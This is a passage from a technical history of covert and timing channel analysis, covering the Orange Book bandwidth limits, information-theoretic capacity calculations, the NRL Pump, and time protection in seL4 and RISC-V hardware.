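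In the second case, a system generates 64-bit encryption keys that each last for an eight-hour session. The Orange Book does not require audits of a channel at 0.1 bits per second, yet such a channel leaks a key in under 11 minutes. Gligor put the appropriate limit at 0.002 bits per second, so that a key expires before it has fully leaked. This example is much stronger than the first, and it shows that the Orange Book's figures can be too lax.

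The figures also applied to each channel separately. The Orange Book did not require developers to add up the rates of several channels, so a system with ten channels just below one bit per second could pass while leaking nearly ten bits per second in total.

Fixed numbers were still useful because evaluators could check them and they made different vendors' products comparable. They also forced developers to measure covert channel bandwidth, and DEC probably would not have put so much work into its clocks without a rating to aim for. Gligor proposed keeping the two thresholds but letting the people who approve a system for a particular site set their values. He also recommended delays that administrators could adjust.

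### Successors that leave the number blank

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, replaced the Orange Book. Its current edition, Common Criteria (2022), has a family of requirements on "illicit information flows", which include covert channels. A product's specification can require the product to limit the capacity of these flows, eliminate some or all of them, or monitor them. Each specification that limits capacity sets its own maximum, whereas the Orange Book gave a figure of one bit per second.

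For US government systems, the relevant text is control SC-31 in SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes. Under the control, as reproduced in SPARTA, a catalogue of threats to spacecraft, an organisation analyses its system for possible covert storage or timing channels and estimates their maximum bandwidth. According to CSF Tools' *SC-31*, optional enhancements include testing some of the channels to see which an attacker could exploit, and reducing the maximum bandwidth to "organization-defined values". In guidance reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-31(2) Maximum Bandwidth*, NIST warns that eliminating covert channels completely is usually impossible without significant performance impacts, especially for timing channels, which is much the same as what Lipner said in 1975.

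NIST says covert channel analysis makes sense for systems where information might flow between security domains without permission, such as those that hold export-controlled information and connect to outside networks, or those that handle several security levels. A GPU shared by tenants who distrust each other fits this general description.

An organisation that fills in the blank can pick 0.002 bits per second for keys and a far higher limit for satellite images, a distinction the Orange Book's figures did not allow for. But it may never fill in the blank. NIST sorts its controls into baselines, the minimum sets for systems of low, moderate and high impact, and CSF Tools shows no baseline that includes testing channels or capping their bandwidth. *System and Communications Protection*, from FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for government use, adds guidance on network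 boundaries and cryptography but none on covert channels. A cloud operator today can therefore meet the baselines without estimating how fast one customer's program could signal to another's, whereas a developer seeking a B2 rating in 1985 had to give a bandwidth figure for every storage channel it found.

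## 1987 to 1996: How covert channel capacity is calculated

The Orange Book asked developers to determine the maximum rate of a covert channel, but trial and error can't establish that maximum. Claude Shannon had worked out the theory of maximum rates in the 1940s for engineers who wanted to send as much information as possible over a telephone or radio link. From 1987, Jonathan Millen, then at MITRE, and a group at the US Naval Research Laboratory applied his theory to covert channels, which defenders want to keep slow.

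### Counting messages on a channel without noise

Suppose a receiver keeps sending the system the same request. The reply takes one clock tick if the sender does nothing, to send a 0, and two ticks if the sender interferes, to send a 1. No other program is running, so the receiver never misreads a reply. Millen calculated the capacity of this channel in 1989, and *The Channel Capacity of a Certain Noisy Timing Channel* (Moskowitz and Miller, 1992) extended the result to systems with noise.

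The noiseless calculation only requires counting. Let N(t) be the number of different messages that take exactly t ticks. One message takes one tick (0), two messages take two ticks (00 and 1), three take three (000, 01 and 10), and five take four. Every longer message starts either with a 0, which leaves t − 1 ticks for the rest, or with a 1, which leaves t − 2. Therefore

N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2).

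A receiver who learns which of N equally likely messages the sender chose has gained log2 N bits. The capacity is log2 N(t) divided by t, for very large t. By then N(t) grows by an almost constant factor x with every tick. Putting x^t into the equation above and dividing through by x^t gives

1 = 1/x + 1/x^2.

The positive solution is (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618, so the capacity is log2 1.618, about 0.69 bits per tick. If a tick is a millisecond, that is about 694 bits per second.

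Simpler codes send fewer bits per tick. A sender that gives every bit a fixed slot of two ticks sends 0.5 bits per tick. A sender that starts each bit as soon as the last one ends, and uses 0s and 1s equally often, takes 1.5 ticks per bit on average and so sends 0.67 bits per tick. The best code uses 0 about 62% of the time because 0 is quicker to send.

The last step gains only 4%, but the gain is larger when the two delays are further apart. Suppose a defender slows only the longer reply, from two ticks to ten. Equal numbers of 0s and 1s would then carry 0.18 bits per tick. The capacity, from 1 = 1/x + 1/x^10, is 0.26 bits per tick, which the sender reaches by using the slow symbol about one time in six. A defender who assumed equal numbers would underestimate the leak by 30%. Gligor warns of this error because designers often add delays only where a request fails.

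On real systems, the time needed to send a bit can depend on the previous bit. Gligor's guide analyzes a channel in Secure Xenix in which the sender either fills a system table of files in use or leaves room in it. Sending a 1 takes 18 milliseconds if the table is already full, but 30 if the sender has to fill it first. Sending a 0 takes about 18 milliseconds either way. Millen's method uses one counting equation for each state of the table and gives a capacity of 47.63 bits per second. The shortcut of averaging the four times gives 47.28, which is close enough here.

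Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, noted that capacity rises from 0.69 to 1 bit per tick if a reply can take any whole number of ticks, starting at one, rather than only one or two. At every tick, the receiver learns one bit, which is whether the reply has come.

### Errors and entropy

Other programs on the system cause the receiver to misread some symbols. Shannon measured the effect with entropy, which is average surprise. An outcome with probability P carries −log2 P bits of surprise. A certain outcome carries none, a fair coin toss carries one bit, and an event with a chance of 1 in 1,024 carries ten. For a choice between two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p, the average is

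H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2 (1 − p).

Now suppose the sender transmits one bit in every time slot of length T, and noise flips each bit independently with probability p. The capacity is

C = (1/T)(1 − H(p)).

The receiver doesn't know which bits the noise flipped. That uncertainty amounts to H(p) bits per slot, and the sender has to use up that much of each slot to resolve it. With slots of one millisecond, the results are:

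| Share of bits flipped | H(p) | Capacity, bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.081 | 919 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 531 |
| 25% | 0.811 | 189 |
| 40% | 0.971 | 29 |
| 49% | 0.9997 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |

The capacity reaches zero only when the error rate is exactly 50%, because the received bits are then independent of the transmitted ones. Above 50% the capacity rises again, because a receiver who knows that most bits arrive wrong can invert them.

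In *Covert Channel Capacity* (1987), Millen used the same formula to connect Shannon's theory with Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference test. He imagined a system that holds a single bit, which flips whenever any user makes an input. The receiver reads the bit from time to time. If q is the probability that the users other than the sender together make an even number of inputs between two readings, the capacity is 1 − H(q) bits per reading.

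The sender in this system interferes with the receiver, so it fails the noninterference test. But the channel's capacity is zero if a third user is equally likely to enter an odd or an even number of inputs. Millen proved that if a sender passes the test and its inputs are independent of everyone else's, no information flows. He called noninterference "pessimistic" because it allows for the possibility that the attacker controls or knows all the other inputs.

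The capacity rises from zero to one bit per reading when the third user logs off, so the right assumption for a defender is the pessimistic one, that only the sender and receiver are running. Gligor's guide accordingly told evaluators to calculate maximum rates on that assumption.

### Mutual information

Slow replies and flipped bits are special cases of a more general quantity. Let X be what the sender puts into the channel and Y what the receiver observes. The mutual information is

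I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X) is the receiver's uncertainty about X beforehand and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains after the observation. If the observation settles the matter, H(X|Y) is zero and all the information gets through. If X and Y are independent, nothing does.

A defender can measure the mutual information between the sent bits and the reply timings by running a sender that transmits known bits, recording the receiver's timings, and counting how often each timing follows each bit. Suppose the sender uses 0 and 1 equally often, a 1 always produces a slow reply, and a 0 produces a fast reply 80% of the time. A fast reply then always means 0. After a slow reply, the bit is a 1 five times out of six, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty. Slow replies make up 60% of the total, so the remaining uncertainty averages 0.39 bits. Subtracting this from the initial uncertainty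 of 1 bit gives mutual information of 0.61 bits per reply.

The mutual information I(X;Y) depends on how often the sender uses each symbol, and an attacker will choose the best mix. Capacity is therefore the largest mutual information any mix can produce. On a timing channel the symbols also take different amounts of time, so capacity is the maximum of I(X;Y) divided by the average time per symbol. This ratio has to be maximised as a whole, because the mix that carries the most information usually isn't the one that takes the least time.

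Noise that corrupts only one of the two symbols is common on shared hardware. *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel* (Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang, 1996) describes a processor that takes jobs in turn from a high-level queue and a low-level one. The receiver's job finishes after one tick if the high-level queue is empty (a 0) and after two if the sender has put a job there (a 1). An innocent high-level program sometimes submits a job, which turns a 0 into a 1, but nothing turns a 1 into a 0.

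They proved that the capacity of such a channel is the logarithm of the root of a three-term equation, much like Millen's. With delays of one and two ticks, the equation works out as

1 = a/x + 1/x^2, where a = p(1 − p)^((1 − p)/p),

and p is the probability that a 0 arrives intact. When p is 1, a is 1 and the equation is Millen's. When p is 0.8, as in the test above, a is about 0.53 and the capacity is 0.38 bits per tick, so corrupting a fifth of the 0s removes 45% of the capacity.

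### What noise buys

Shannon's best-known formula covers a continuous signal, such as a radio wave, with bandwidth W, average power P and random noise of power N:

C = W log2 (1 + P/N).

Shannon's formula for the capacity of a channel with Gaussian noise is C = W log2(1 + P/N), where W is bandwidth, P is signal power and N is noise power. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, cite it to object to the Orange Book's use of "bandwidth" for capacity, because capacity also depends on P and N. A signal of bandwidth W allows 2W independent readings per second, so each reading carries up to ½ log2(1 + P/N) bits. A defender who adds noise to delays increases N, which reduces the number of bits each reading can carry.

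Suppose a sender can shift a delay by D, which means D/2 to either side of the average, and the noise has standard deviation s. Then P/N is (D/2s)^2. When D is much smaller than s, the capacity per use is approximately

(D/2s)^2 / (2 ln 2).

If a sender shifts a delay by one microsecond, 1,000 times a second, the capacity is about 1.8 bits per second when the noise is 10 microseconds. When the noise is 100 microseconds, the capacity is 0.018 bits per second, or one bit every 55 seconds. Increasing the noise tenfold cuts the capacity to a hundredth, but no finite amount of noise reduces it to zero.

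More noise also means more delay for everyone. A system can hold a reply back but can't deliver it early, so ten times the noise means roughly ten times the added wait. Even so, cutting the leak a hundredfold is worth a tenfold increase in the added wait, provided that the sender can't enlarge D. If the sender finds a way to make D ten times as long, the leak returns to its original rate.

Capacity also depends on the shape of the noise. The formula assumes Gaussian noise (the bell curve), which reduces capacity the most for a given power. Sundaresan and Verdú (2000), in *Robust Decoding for Timing Channels*, recall the known result that a receiver can achieve at least Shannon's rate against any steady noise of the same power. Other noise can reduce capacity far less. For example, if a system adds either nothing or exactly 200 microseconds to each reply, with equal probability, the standard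 deviation is 100 microseconds, but a receiver with a good clock can still detect every one-microsecond shift.

Moskowitz and Miller studied noise like that on an ordinary busy computer. They kept the one-tick and two-tick replies, but added a random wait to each and let the receiver give up after two ticks and record a 1. If the wait averages one tick, the capacity falls from 0.69 to about 0.24 bits per tick. They proposed that a system could estimate this noise from its own performance statistics and start background work whenever the noise fell too low, to keep the capacity within a limit without slowing users more than necessary.

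Adding noise can also slow legitimate work too much to be justified. Moskowitz and Kang describe a database in which an update goes through only if every user holding a copy votes for it. When a low-level user proposes an update, a high-level user can send them a 1 by voting against it or a 0 by voting for it. Random rejections would help hide these votes. With 15 users who each reject 10% of updates at random, the capacity drops from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15, but an honest update needs nearly five attempts on average.

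### Counting events

All of these figures rely on a model of the noise. A cruder bound does without one. If the receiver sees at most r events per second, and can tell at most k different outcomes apart for each event, the capacity is no more than

r × log2 k bits per second.

After n events with k possible outcomes each, the receiver has seen one of at most k^n sequences, so it can distinguish at most k^n messages. This limit holds for any code, any sender behaviour and any level of noise. For example, a system that shows the receiver one event every 10 seconds, with 16 possible outcomes, leaks at most 4 bits per event, or 0.4 bits per second. Lowe (2004) formally defined capacity using a similar count, the number of a high-level user's behaviours that a low-level user can tell apart.

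The hard part is counting every outcome. If the event can arrive at any millisecond in its 10-second window, each of the 16 values has 10,000 possible arrival times, which raises the bound more than fourfold, to 1.7 bits per second. A defender who wants the lower figure has to release events on a fixed schedule, even when there is nothing to report, because a missing event is also an outcome.

The bound is usually loose because it ignores noise, which reduces a channel's capacity. It suits systems that handle few events or can tolerate slowing them all down. Millen recalled a system with a setting that added a chosen number of milliseconds to every operating system call. Increasing the delay reduces r for every channel that uses those calls, but it also slows every honest program.

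### Short messages

Capacity measures the rate a channel can sustain over very long messages, so it can be badly misleading about short ones, as Moskowitz and Kang showed. They imagined a noiseless channel on which the first bit takes one tick and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits takes 2^n − 1 ticks, so the rate approaches zero as the message grows. The capacity is therefore exactly zero, even though the channel delivers four bits without error in 15 ticks.

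How much this matters depends on the length of a tick. At one nanosecond per tick, 30 bits take about a second and 60 bits take 36 years. The channel is too slow to ever leak a large file, but it can leak nearly half of a 64-bit key in a second, which leaves the attacker only 17 billion combinations to try. Their other example, a channel that carries 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterward, also has zero capacity.

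Their remedy was the small message criterion, which consists of a message length n, a time, and a fidelity, the percentage accuracy of the transmission. A defender uses these three numbers to limit how much the system may leak, for instance to no more than 10 bits in a week at 90% fidelity, and applies this limit alongside one on capacity. More sensitive data can have a stricter criterion.

Fidelity belongs in the criterion because capacity assumes a receiver who needs almost no errors, and many receivers can tolerate more. On the channel above, which flips 10% of its bits, a spy who wants a recognisable photograph can skip error correction and receive all 1,000 bits per second instead of 531. For an encryption key, where one wrong bit can spoil the result, the relevant rate is 531.

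The criterion describes what a defender cares about better than capacity alone does. However, Moskowitz and Kang did not recommend values for it, give a general method for testing whether a channel meets it, or apply it to their own database example.

### The Pump

Moskowitz and Kang also argued that covert channels can never disappear completely from practical high-security systems. They supported this with examples instead of a proof, and the most persuasive involve acknowledgements. The Bell-LaPadula rules allow a low-level system to send data to a high-level one. If the high system confirms each message, it can signal to the low system by varying its reply time. If it confirms nothing, messages may be lost without the sender detecting it. In a payroll system, the low side might reset an employee's hours to zero before the high side had read them.

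Kang and Moskowitz designed the Pump for this problem. It is a trusted device that sits between the two systems and works as follows:

1. The low system sends a message to the Pump and waits for an acknowledgement before sending the next.
2. The Pump stores the message in a buffer with room for n messages, waits a random time, and acknowledges it.
3. The Pump passes stored messages to the high system in order, and deletes each one when the high system confirms it.

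The buffer breaks the direct link because the low system now gets its acknowledgements from the Pump, but two Trojan horses, one on each side, can restore it. The one on the high side stops accepting messages until the buffer is full. The Pump then can't accept a new message until the high system takes an old one, so the high side controls the timing of every acknowledgement. Without the random waits, Kang and Moskowitz put the capacity at up to one bit per minimum acknowledgement time, or 1,000 bits per second if that time is one millisecond.

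The random waits prevent the buffer from staying full. The Pump keeps a moving average of the high system's most recent response times and sets its waits so that the low system's acknowledgements take about the same time on average. If the high side slows down to fill the buffer, the average rises, the low side must slow down too, and the buffer begins to empty. The Pump barely slows honest traffic, because over time the low system can't send faster than the high system reads. The noise in fuzzy time and the database scheme degrades performance for honest users even when no one is leaking data, so the Pump is a much better design where it can be used.

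The waits have to follow a distribution without an upper limit. If the Pump chose each wait uniformly between zero and some maximum, the high side could hold a message for longer than the maximum, and the low side could detect with certainty that the delay was deliberate. Kang and Moskowitz used the exponential distribution, in which longer waits are rarer but never impossible. In practice the low side has to time out eventually, but the timeout can be very long.

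They concluded that the Pump divides the worst-case capacity by at least n, the buffer size, as long as the moving average covers at least n responses. A buffer of 100 messages would reduce 1,000 bits per second to 10 or less. They didn't prove this limit for every attack strategy, but they examined three and judged that combining them would not gain an order of magnitude. In one of the three, the high side signals through the moving average, and they acknowledged that a full analysis would need methods that security researchers had not yet used.

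The laboratory completed a hardware version in January 2004, and about 60 were in use at Defense Department sites, according to *The Pump*, a set of slides by Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck. Analysis of the pump continued for years afterwards, including in *Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump* (Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues, 2012).

### Bits through queues

A server with a queue is an even simpler timing channel. The sender submits jobs with harmless contents and encodes the message in the time between them. The server takes a random amount of time to process each job, and the receiver observes when each job finishes. Anantharam and Verdú (1996) calculated the capacity of this channel in *Bits through queues*.

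The capacity is lowest when service times follow the exponential distribution, which the Pump uses. If the server can handle μ jobs per second and the sender submits λ, the timing then carries λ log2 (μ/λ) bits per second. Submitting more jobs gives the sender more gaps to use, but it also builds up a queue, and queued jobs come out at intervals that depend on the server alone. The sender can leak the most by submitting μ/e jobs per second, about 37% of what the server can handle, which gives a capacity of 0.53 bits per average service time. A server that handles 1,000 jobs per second can therefore leak up to 531 bits per second through timing alone.

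Any other distribution of service times with the same average gives a capacity at least as high, so 0.53 bits is a floor. Sundaresan and Verdú showed that a receiver can reach this floor without knowing the distribution. The receiver compares the departure times with each possible message and picks the message that requires the least total work from the server. This takes only additions, subtractions and comparisons, but the number of messages to compare grows exponentially with their length.

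Sundaresan and Verdú also considered a server that deliberately delays jobs to jam the channel, subject to a limit on the average delay. If the delays double the average time a job spends in service, the sender and receiver can still achieve half of the original 0.53 bits per service time, provided the server doesn't know which code they are using. If the delays increase that time tenfold, the pair can still achieve a tenth. Tenfold Gaussian noise cuts capacity a hundredfold, but the reduction is smaller here because the sender isn't limited to a fixed shift D and can space its jobs further apart to match the longer delays.

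Letting the sender see when each job finishes doesn't raise the capacity of the exponential server. For other servers, the question stayed open until Aptel and Tchamkerten found a condition under which this feedback does raise capacity (*Bits Through Queues With Feedback*, 2017).

These results apply closely to a system that lets data out through a monitored queue, but they don't transfer directly to two tenants competing for memory, where the receiver times its own requests and not the sender's. In an earlier conference paper, Anantharam and Verdú (1994) showed that a queue serving μ one-bit packets per second can carry more than μ bits per second, because the timing of the packets also carries information. A limit that counts only the contents of messages therefore allows slightly more leakage than intended.

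### What a measured rate proves

A working covert channel, like the one DEC's engineers timed on the VAX, gives only a lower bound on capacity. The capacity formula for a channel that flips bits at random turns the measured raw rate and error rate into such a bound. If the errors come in bursts, the capacity is higher, because a code can exploit the pattern. The mutual information measured for the test sender's mix of symbols is also a lower bound, but with too few samples, chance patterns will inflate the estimate. A failed attack shows very little about capacity, because the next attacker may find a clearer signal.

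Only analysis can give an upper bound on capacity, since the bound has to cover every code and strategy open to the sender. The event count gives such a bound for any system whose events and outcomes the defender can count, and Millen's method gives one for a channel whose states and timings the analyst knows. Gligor's advice on measurement also favours high estimates. It tells evaluators to time the fastest operations that affect the channel, ignore the time the sender and receiver spend synchronising, and use the shortest switching time between programs that they observe in many repetitions.

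An upper bound still depends on its assumptions. Kang and Moskowitz's figure of one bit per minimum acknowledgement time holds if the possible delays are whole multiples of that minimum. If the minimum is one millisecond but the receiver can distinguish delays that differ by a tenth of a millisecond, the counting method gives about 2,600 bits per second instead of 1,000.

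## 2005 to 2024: Removing timing channels from ordinary processors

The problem that the Orange Book had addressed on military computers later appeared on ordinary processors. A processor runs fast because it keeps recently used data and other traces of past activity nearby, and the traces one program leaves can speed up or slow down the next. In 2005 Colin Percival published an attack in which one program spied on another through a cache they shared. Cloud companies then began running different customers' virtual machines on the same chips, and browsers and phones began running code from strangers. By 2015 researchers were extracting encryption keys from programs on other cores of the same processor. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, removed the need for a malicious insider by making an innocent program briefly execute instructions that read a secret and signal it through a timing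 channel.

Most of these attacks use a method called prime-and-probe. The receiver fills a cache with its own data, lets the sender run, and then measures how long it takes to read the data back. The receiver can tell from the total time how many cache lines, the small blocks in which a cache stores data, the sender pushed out.

Adding noise, as fuzzy time did, only slows such a channel. In *Time Protection*, Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) set out to remove it. They argued that operating systems, which already stop programs from reading each other's memory, should also stop them from affecting each other's timing, without relying on the programs to cooperate. They built this into seL4, a small operating system kernel. It already had a machine-checked proof that programs can't signal through any storage the kernel knows about, but the proof did not cover timing.

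### The steps of time protection

The unit of protection is the domain, a group of programs that may communicate freely with each other but not with other groups. Any hardware that holds traces of a domain's activity must be either divided between domains or wiped before another domain uses it.

The first step is to wipe, or flush, everything private to a core whenever the core switches domains. This covers the L1 caches, the TLBs and the branch predictor, which guesses where a program will jump next. Without the flush, a prime-and-probe channel through the L1 data cache carried about four bits per symbol on an Intel processor.

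Flushing doesn't work for caches that several cores share, because another domain may be using the cache at the same time. It is also slow. Flushing and refilling every cache on the Intel chip took about half a millisecond, compared with 27 microseconds for the L1 caches alone.

The second step therefore divides the shared caches by page colour. A cache uses part of a memory address to decide where a line may go. In a large cache, some of those address bits belong to the page number, which the operating system chooses when it allocates memory. Pages fall into groups called colours, and pages of different colours never compete for the same cache space. A cache of size S with w places for each line and pages of size P has S/(wP) colours. The Intel chip's 256-kilobyte L2 cache has eight places per line and four-kilobyte pages, which gives eight colours. Its 32-kilobyte L1 cache has only one,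 so the system has to flush it.

Ge and colleagues reproduced a known attack on the encryption program GnuPG, in which a program on one core observes GnuPG decrypting a file on another core and infers the bits of the key from the gaps between squaring operations. The attack worked without cache colouring, but the attacker could observe nothing when the last-level cache was coloured.

The third step gives each domain its own copy of the kernel. Colouring only the user programs leaves them sharing the kernel's code, which also occupies cache space. A sender made one of three system calls, or none, and a receiver on the same core counted how many of its cache lines the kernel had displaced. This channel carried 0.79 bits every two milliseconds, or 395 bits per second. With separate kernels, it carried 0.0006 bits in the same interval.

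In seL4, the first program to start divides the free memory into coloured pools, copies a kernel into each, starts a program in each and exits. The kernel itself has no policy on which programs to separate. A few variables must remain shared, such as the current scheduling decision, and the kernel reads all of them at every switch so that the reads leave the same trace each time.

Flushing itself creates a timing channel. The L1 data cache has to write modified lines back to memory before it can discard them, so the switch takes longer when the sender has modified more lines. On an Arm processor, this channel carried 1.4 bits per switch. The fourth step is to pad the switch by having the kernel wait until a fixed time after the timer interrupt before it starts the next domain. That time has to be long enough for the slowest possible switch, and Ge and colleagues set it at about 60 microseconds.

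A sender can also signal with interrupts. It sets a timer to go off during the receiver's turn, and the receiver notices the interruption. The kernel prevents this by blocking all interrupts except those that belong to the running domain and the timer that ends its turn.

### What the measurements found

Ge and colleagues sent long sequences of random symbols and estimated the mutual information between the symbols and the receiver's timings. Even a closed channel shows a little information by chance. They therefore shuffled the timings 100 times to break any link with the symbols, and calculated a threshold that noise alone would rarely exceed. An estimate above the threshold counts as a leak. These are the results for programs taking turns on one core of the Intel processor, in thousandths of a bit per symbol:

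| Hardware | Unprotected | With time protection | Noise threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| L1 instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| TLB | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
| Branch targets | 1,500 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Branch history | 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L2 cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |

The L2 cache still leaks, even though colouring divides it. Ge and colleagues attributed the leak to the prefetcher, which fetches data it predicts a program will need. Switching the prefetcher off reduced the leak to 6.4 thousandths of a bit per symbol. At one symbol every two milliseconds, as in the kernel test, the original leak is about 25 bits per second, which would transmit a 256-bit key in about ten seconds. A better encoding might leak data faster.

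Ge and colleagues treated any channel below a thousandth of a bit as closed or negligible, which is reasonable for most purposes but too lax for cryptographic keys. A channel that leaks a thousandth of a bit 500 times a second carries half a bit per second, enough to reveal a 256-bit key in under nine minutes. The Arm results are also less certain than the Intel ones. After padding, one Arm test showed an apparent leak of 210 thousandths of a bit, below the threshold of 237, but with that much noise a small real leak would be hard to detect.

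Protection slowed most programs in Splash-2, a set of scientific benchmarks, by less than 2% on the Intel chip when they could use only half of the cache colours. In the hardest Intel test, a program shared its core with an attacker and its running time included padding. It ran 5.5% slower with half the cache and 0.4% slower with three-quarters. One Arm program ran 2% faster under protection because colouring stopped the attacker from displacing its data.

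These figures assume turns of 10 milliseconds. A 59-microsecond wait is about 0.6% of a turn that long, but nearly 6% of a one-millisecond turn. The benchmarks also leave out the processor idle time that Van Vleck identified on Multics, which occurs when a domain runs out of work before its turn ends.

### A contract with the hardware

The Intel leak came from hardware that the operating system couldn't control. x86 processors had no instruction for flushing only the L1 caches, so the kernel had to displace their contents by reading through a buffer of the same size. This works only if the cache discards lines in the expected order, and the manufacturer doesn't document the order it uses. Neither the Intel nor the Arm chip could reset everything else on the core.

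Ge and colleagues concluded that hardware makers need to promise more than they do now. An instruction set specifies what each instruction computes, but not how long it takes or what traces it leaves. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, describes the missing promise as a guarantee that the system can either divide every piece of hidden state between domains, or reset it and then wait out the worst-case delay.

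RISC-V, an open instruction set that anyone may extend, made it possible to test such a promise. Krste Asanović had suggested a "temporal fence" on the RISC-V mailing list, and *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) turned the idea into an instruction, fence.t, that separates the timing of what follows it from what came before. Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, then compared three versions of fence.t with a software-only defence on CVA6, a simple core that executes instructions in order. They ran the core on a reprogrammable chip, with seL4 and a coloured L2 cache. For one design of the L1 data cache, the leaks were as follows, again in thousandths of a bit per symbol:

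| Defence | Leak | Noise threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,629 | 0.5 |
| Software only | 1,165 | 0.5 |
| Flush caches, TLBs and branch predictors | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| Also flush other parts known to affect timing | 248.4 | 10.0 |
| Erase all non-architectural state | 21.9 | 27.8 |

The software defence failed because CVA6 pseudo-randomly selects which cache line to discard, so the kernel can't be sure of displacing every line. The basic flush cleared the caches but not the circuit that generates those selections or the circuits that set the order of memory requests. The second version cleared these too, but leaked far more in some runs. This happened because the reset signal reached different parts of the core at different times, so a part that had not yet reset could pass information to one that had. Wistoff and colleagues observed that such small channels stand out more once the other resets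 have removed the noise that hid them.

The third version, which they called microreset, erases everything on the core except the architectural state, which is everything the instruction set defines, such as the registers a program can name. Before erasing, it saves the program's place, writes modified cache data back to memory, and waits for outstanding memory operations to finish. The designers now need to list what must survive instead of every component that might leak. On a single core, this largely avoids Lampson's difficulty of finding every channel.

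Only microreset closed every on-core channel tested: both L1 caches, the data TLB and two parts of the branch predictor, each under two cache designs. One of the ten results exceeded its noise threshold by 0.0001 bits, which chance alone easily explains in ten tests at 95% confidence.

Padding was as important as erasure. With a cache that holds modified data until it has to write it back, microreset without padding created a channel of nearly eight bits per switch, the most the test could register. With padding, each switch took about 21,000 extra cycles, nearly all of them for writing back the cache. That is 2.1% of the time on a 1 GHz core that switches every millisecond. With a cache that writes every change to memory immediately, a switch needs only 3,000 extra cycles, or 0.3%. The software defence took about 40,000 cycles and still left most of the leak. The circuitry for fence.t added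 about 0.4% to the core's area.

Out-of-order processors, which rearrange instructions to avoid waiting, are harder to reset. They keep a program's registers in a larger pool, with a table that records where each one is. The table affects timing, so the system should erase it, but erasing it would lose the program's data. Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024), in *fence.t.s*, called state like this table mixed state. In their solution, the operating system copies the registers to memory before the reset and loads them back afterwards. They tried it on OpenC910, a commercial out-of-order RISC-V core, and had to add only one instruction to the hardware. Leaks through the two L1 caches and the branch history table fell below the noise threshold. With turns of 10 milliseconds, programs ran 1.0% slower on average. The padded switch takes 0.15% of each turn, so most of the slowdown comes from restarting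 with empty caches and an untrained branch predictor.

This is strong evidence that removal is affordable on a fast core, although the published results cover fewer components than the 2022 tests did.

### What the proofs establish

Ge and colleagues acknowledged that sampled data can never prove the absence of a leak. In *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019) argued that a proof doesn't require exact instruction timings, which nobody outside the manufacturer knows for a modern chip. It requires only knowing which hardware state the timings depend on. If an instruction's duration is a fixed function of state that other domains can't influence, those domains can't influence the duration either, whatever the function is.

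They sketched the argument for each kind of step a domain can take. On-core state, which the kernel flushed at the last switch, and the domain's own part of the shared caches determine how long an ordinary instruction takes. The same reasoning applies to a system call, because it runs in the domain's own copy of the kernel. The timer interrupt that ends a turn leads to a switch of constant length. The argument thus turns a question about time into one about storage, which seL4's existing proofs could handle.

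This was hard to do because the order in which a program accesses memory matters, and the processor may change that order. In *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) had the model of seL4 record every address that the kernel might access on a domain's behalf, then reasoned about every possible sequence of accesses within that set. They checked the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument.

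Their theorem is conditional. Suppose that the model of the kernel already keeps domains' data confidential, that the kernel touches only addresses in the running domain's share, and that it carries out each switch correctly. Then no secret reaches any hardware state that another domain can observe during its own turn. The theorem also assumes that:

- one operation returns all on-core state to a fixed value;
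- the shared caches really do keep colours apart, so that the time to reach an address depends only on lines competing for the same space;
- the kernel can wait until a set time, and knows the longest that everything before it can take;
- the machine has one core, which runs one thread at a time, and the domains are not supposed to communicate at all.

A hardware feature that breaks one of these assumptions could leak without contradicting the theorem.

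The work also found a flaw in the original design. Ge and colleagues had the kernel read its few shared variables at every switch to leave the cache in a known state. Buckley and colleagues concluded that no sequence of ordinary reads can guarantee this unless one knows how the cache chooses which lines to discard. They avoided the problem by reducing the shared data to almost nothing. They also repeated the kernel-code attack on the RISC-V core, where separate kernels reduced the leak from 9.6 to 0.1 thousandths of a bit, the level of noise.

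The theorem doesn't yet apply to the seL4 code. Tracking addresses broke many existing proofs, and more than 685 breakages remained when the team changed its method, according to Sison's *Where are we with Time Protection?* (2026). In September 2026, the proofs for the abstract model and for its link to the C code were still in progress.

### Programs that run at the same moment

Time protection works for domains that take turns on a core. When two domains run at once on different cores, they also compete for the connections to memory, as the processors in DEC's VAX did. These connections store nothing to flush, and colouring doesn't divide their capacity. Intel offers a feature that limits each core's memory bandwidth, but Ge and colleagues considered it too approximate to stop a covert channel. Heiser and colleagues thought time protection could extend to these connections fairly easily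 if hardware could partition them, which no mainstream hardware did in 2019.

They also rejected hyperthreading between domains, calling it fundamentally insecure for domains that distrust each other. A hyperthreaded core runs two programs at once on the same L1 caches and other parts, so that one can use what the other leaves idle.

For public clouds, Ge and colleagues did not address the memory connection, because customers' virtual machines can already send data over the network and nobody had demonstrated a practical side channel through a memory bus. That reasoning doesn't apply to a confined program without a network connection, so for that case they assumed that only one domain runs at a time across the whole machine. Gligor had suggested much the same for shared memory buses, and both approaches leave processors idle.

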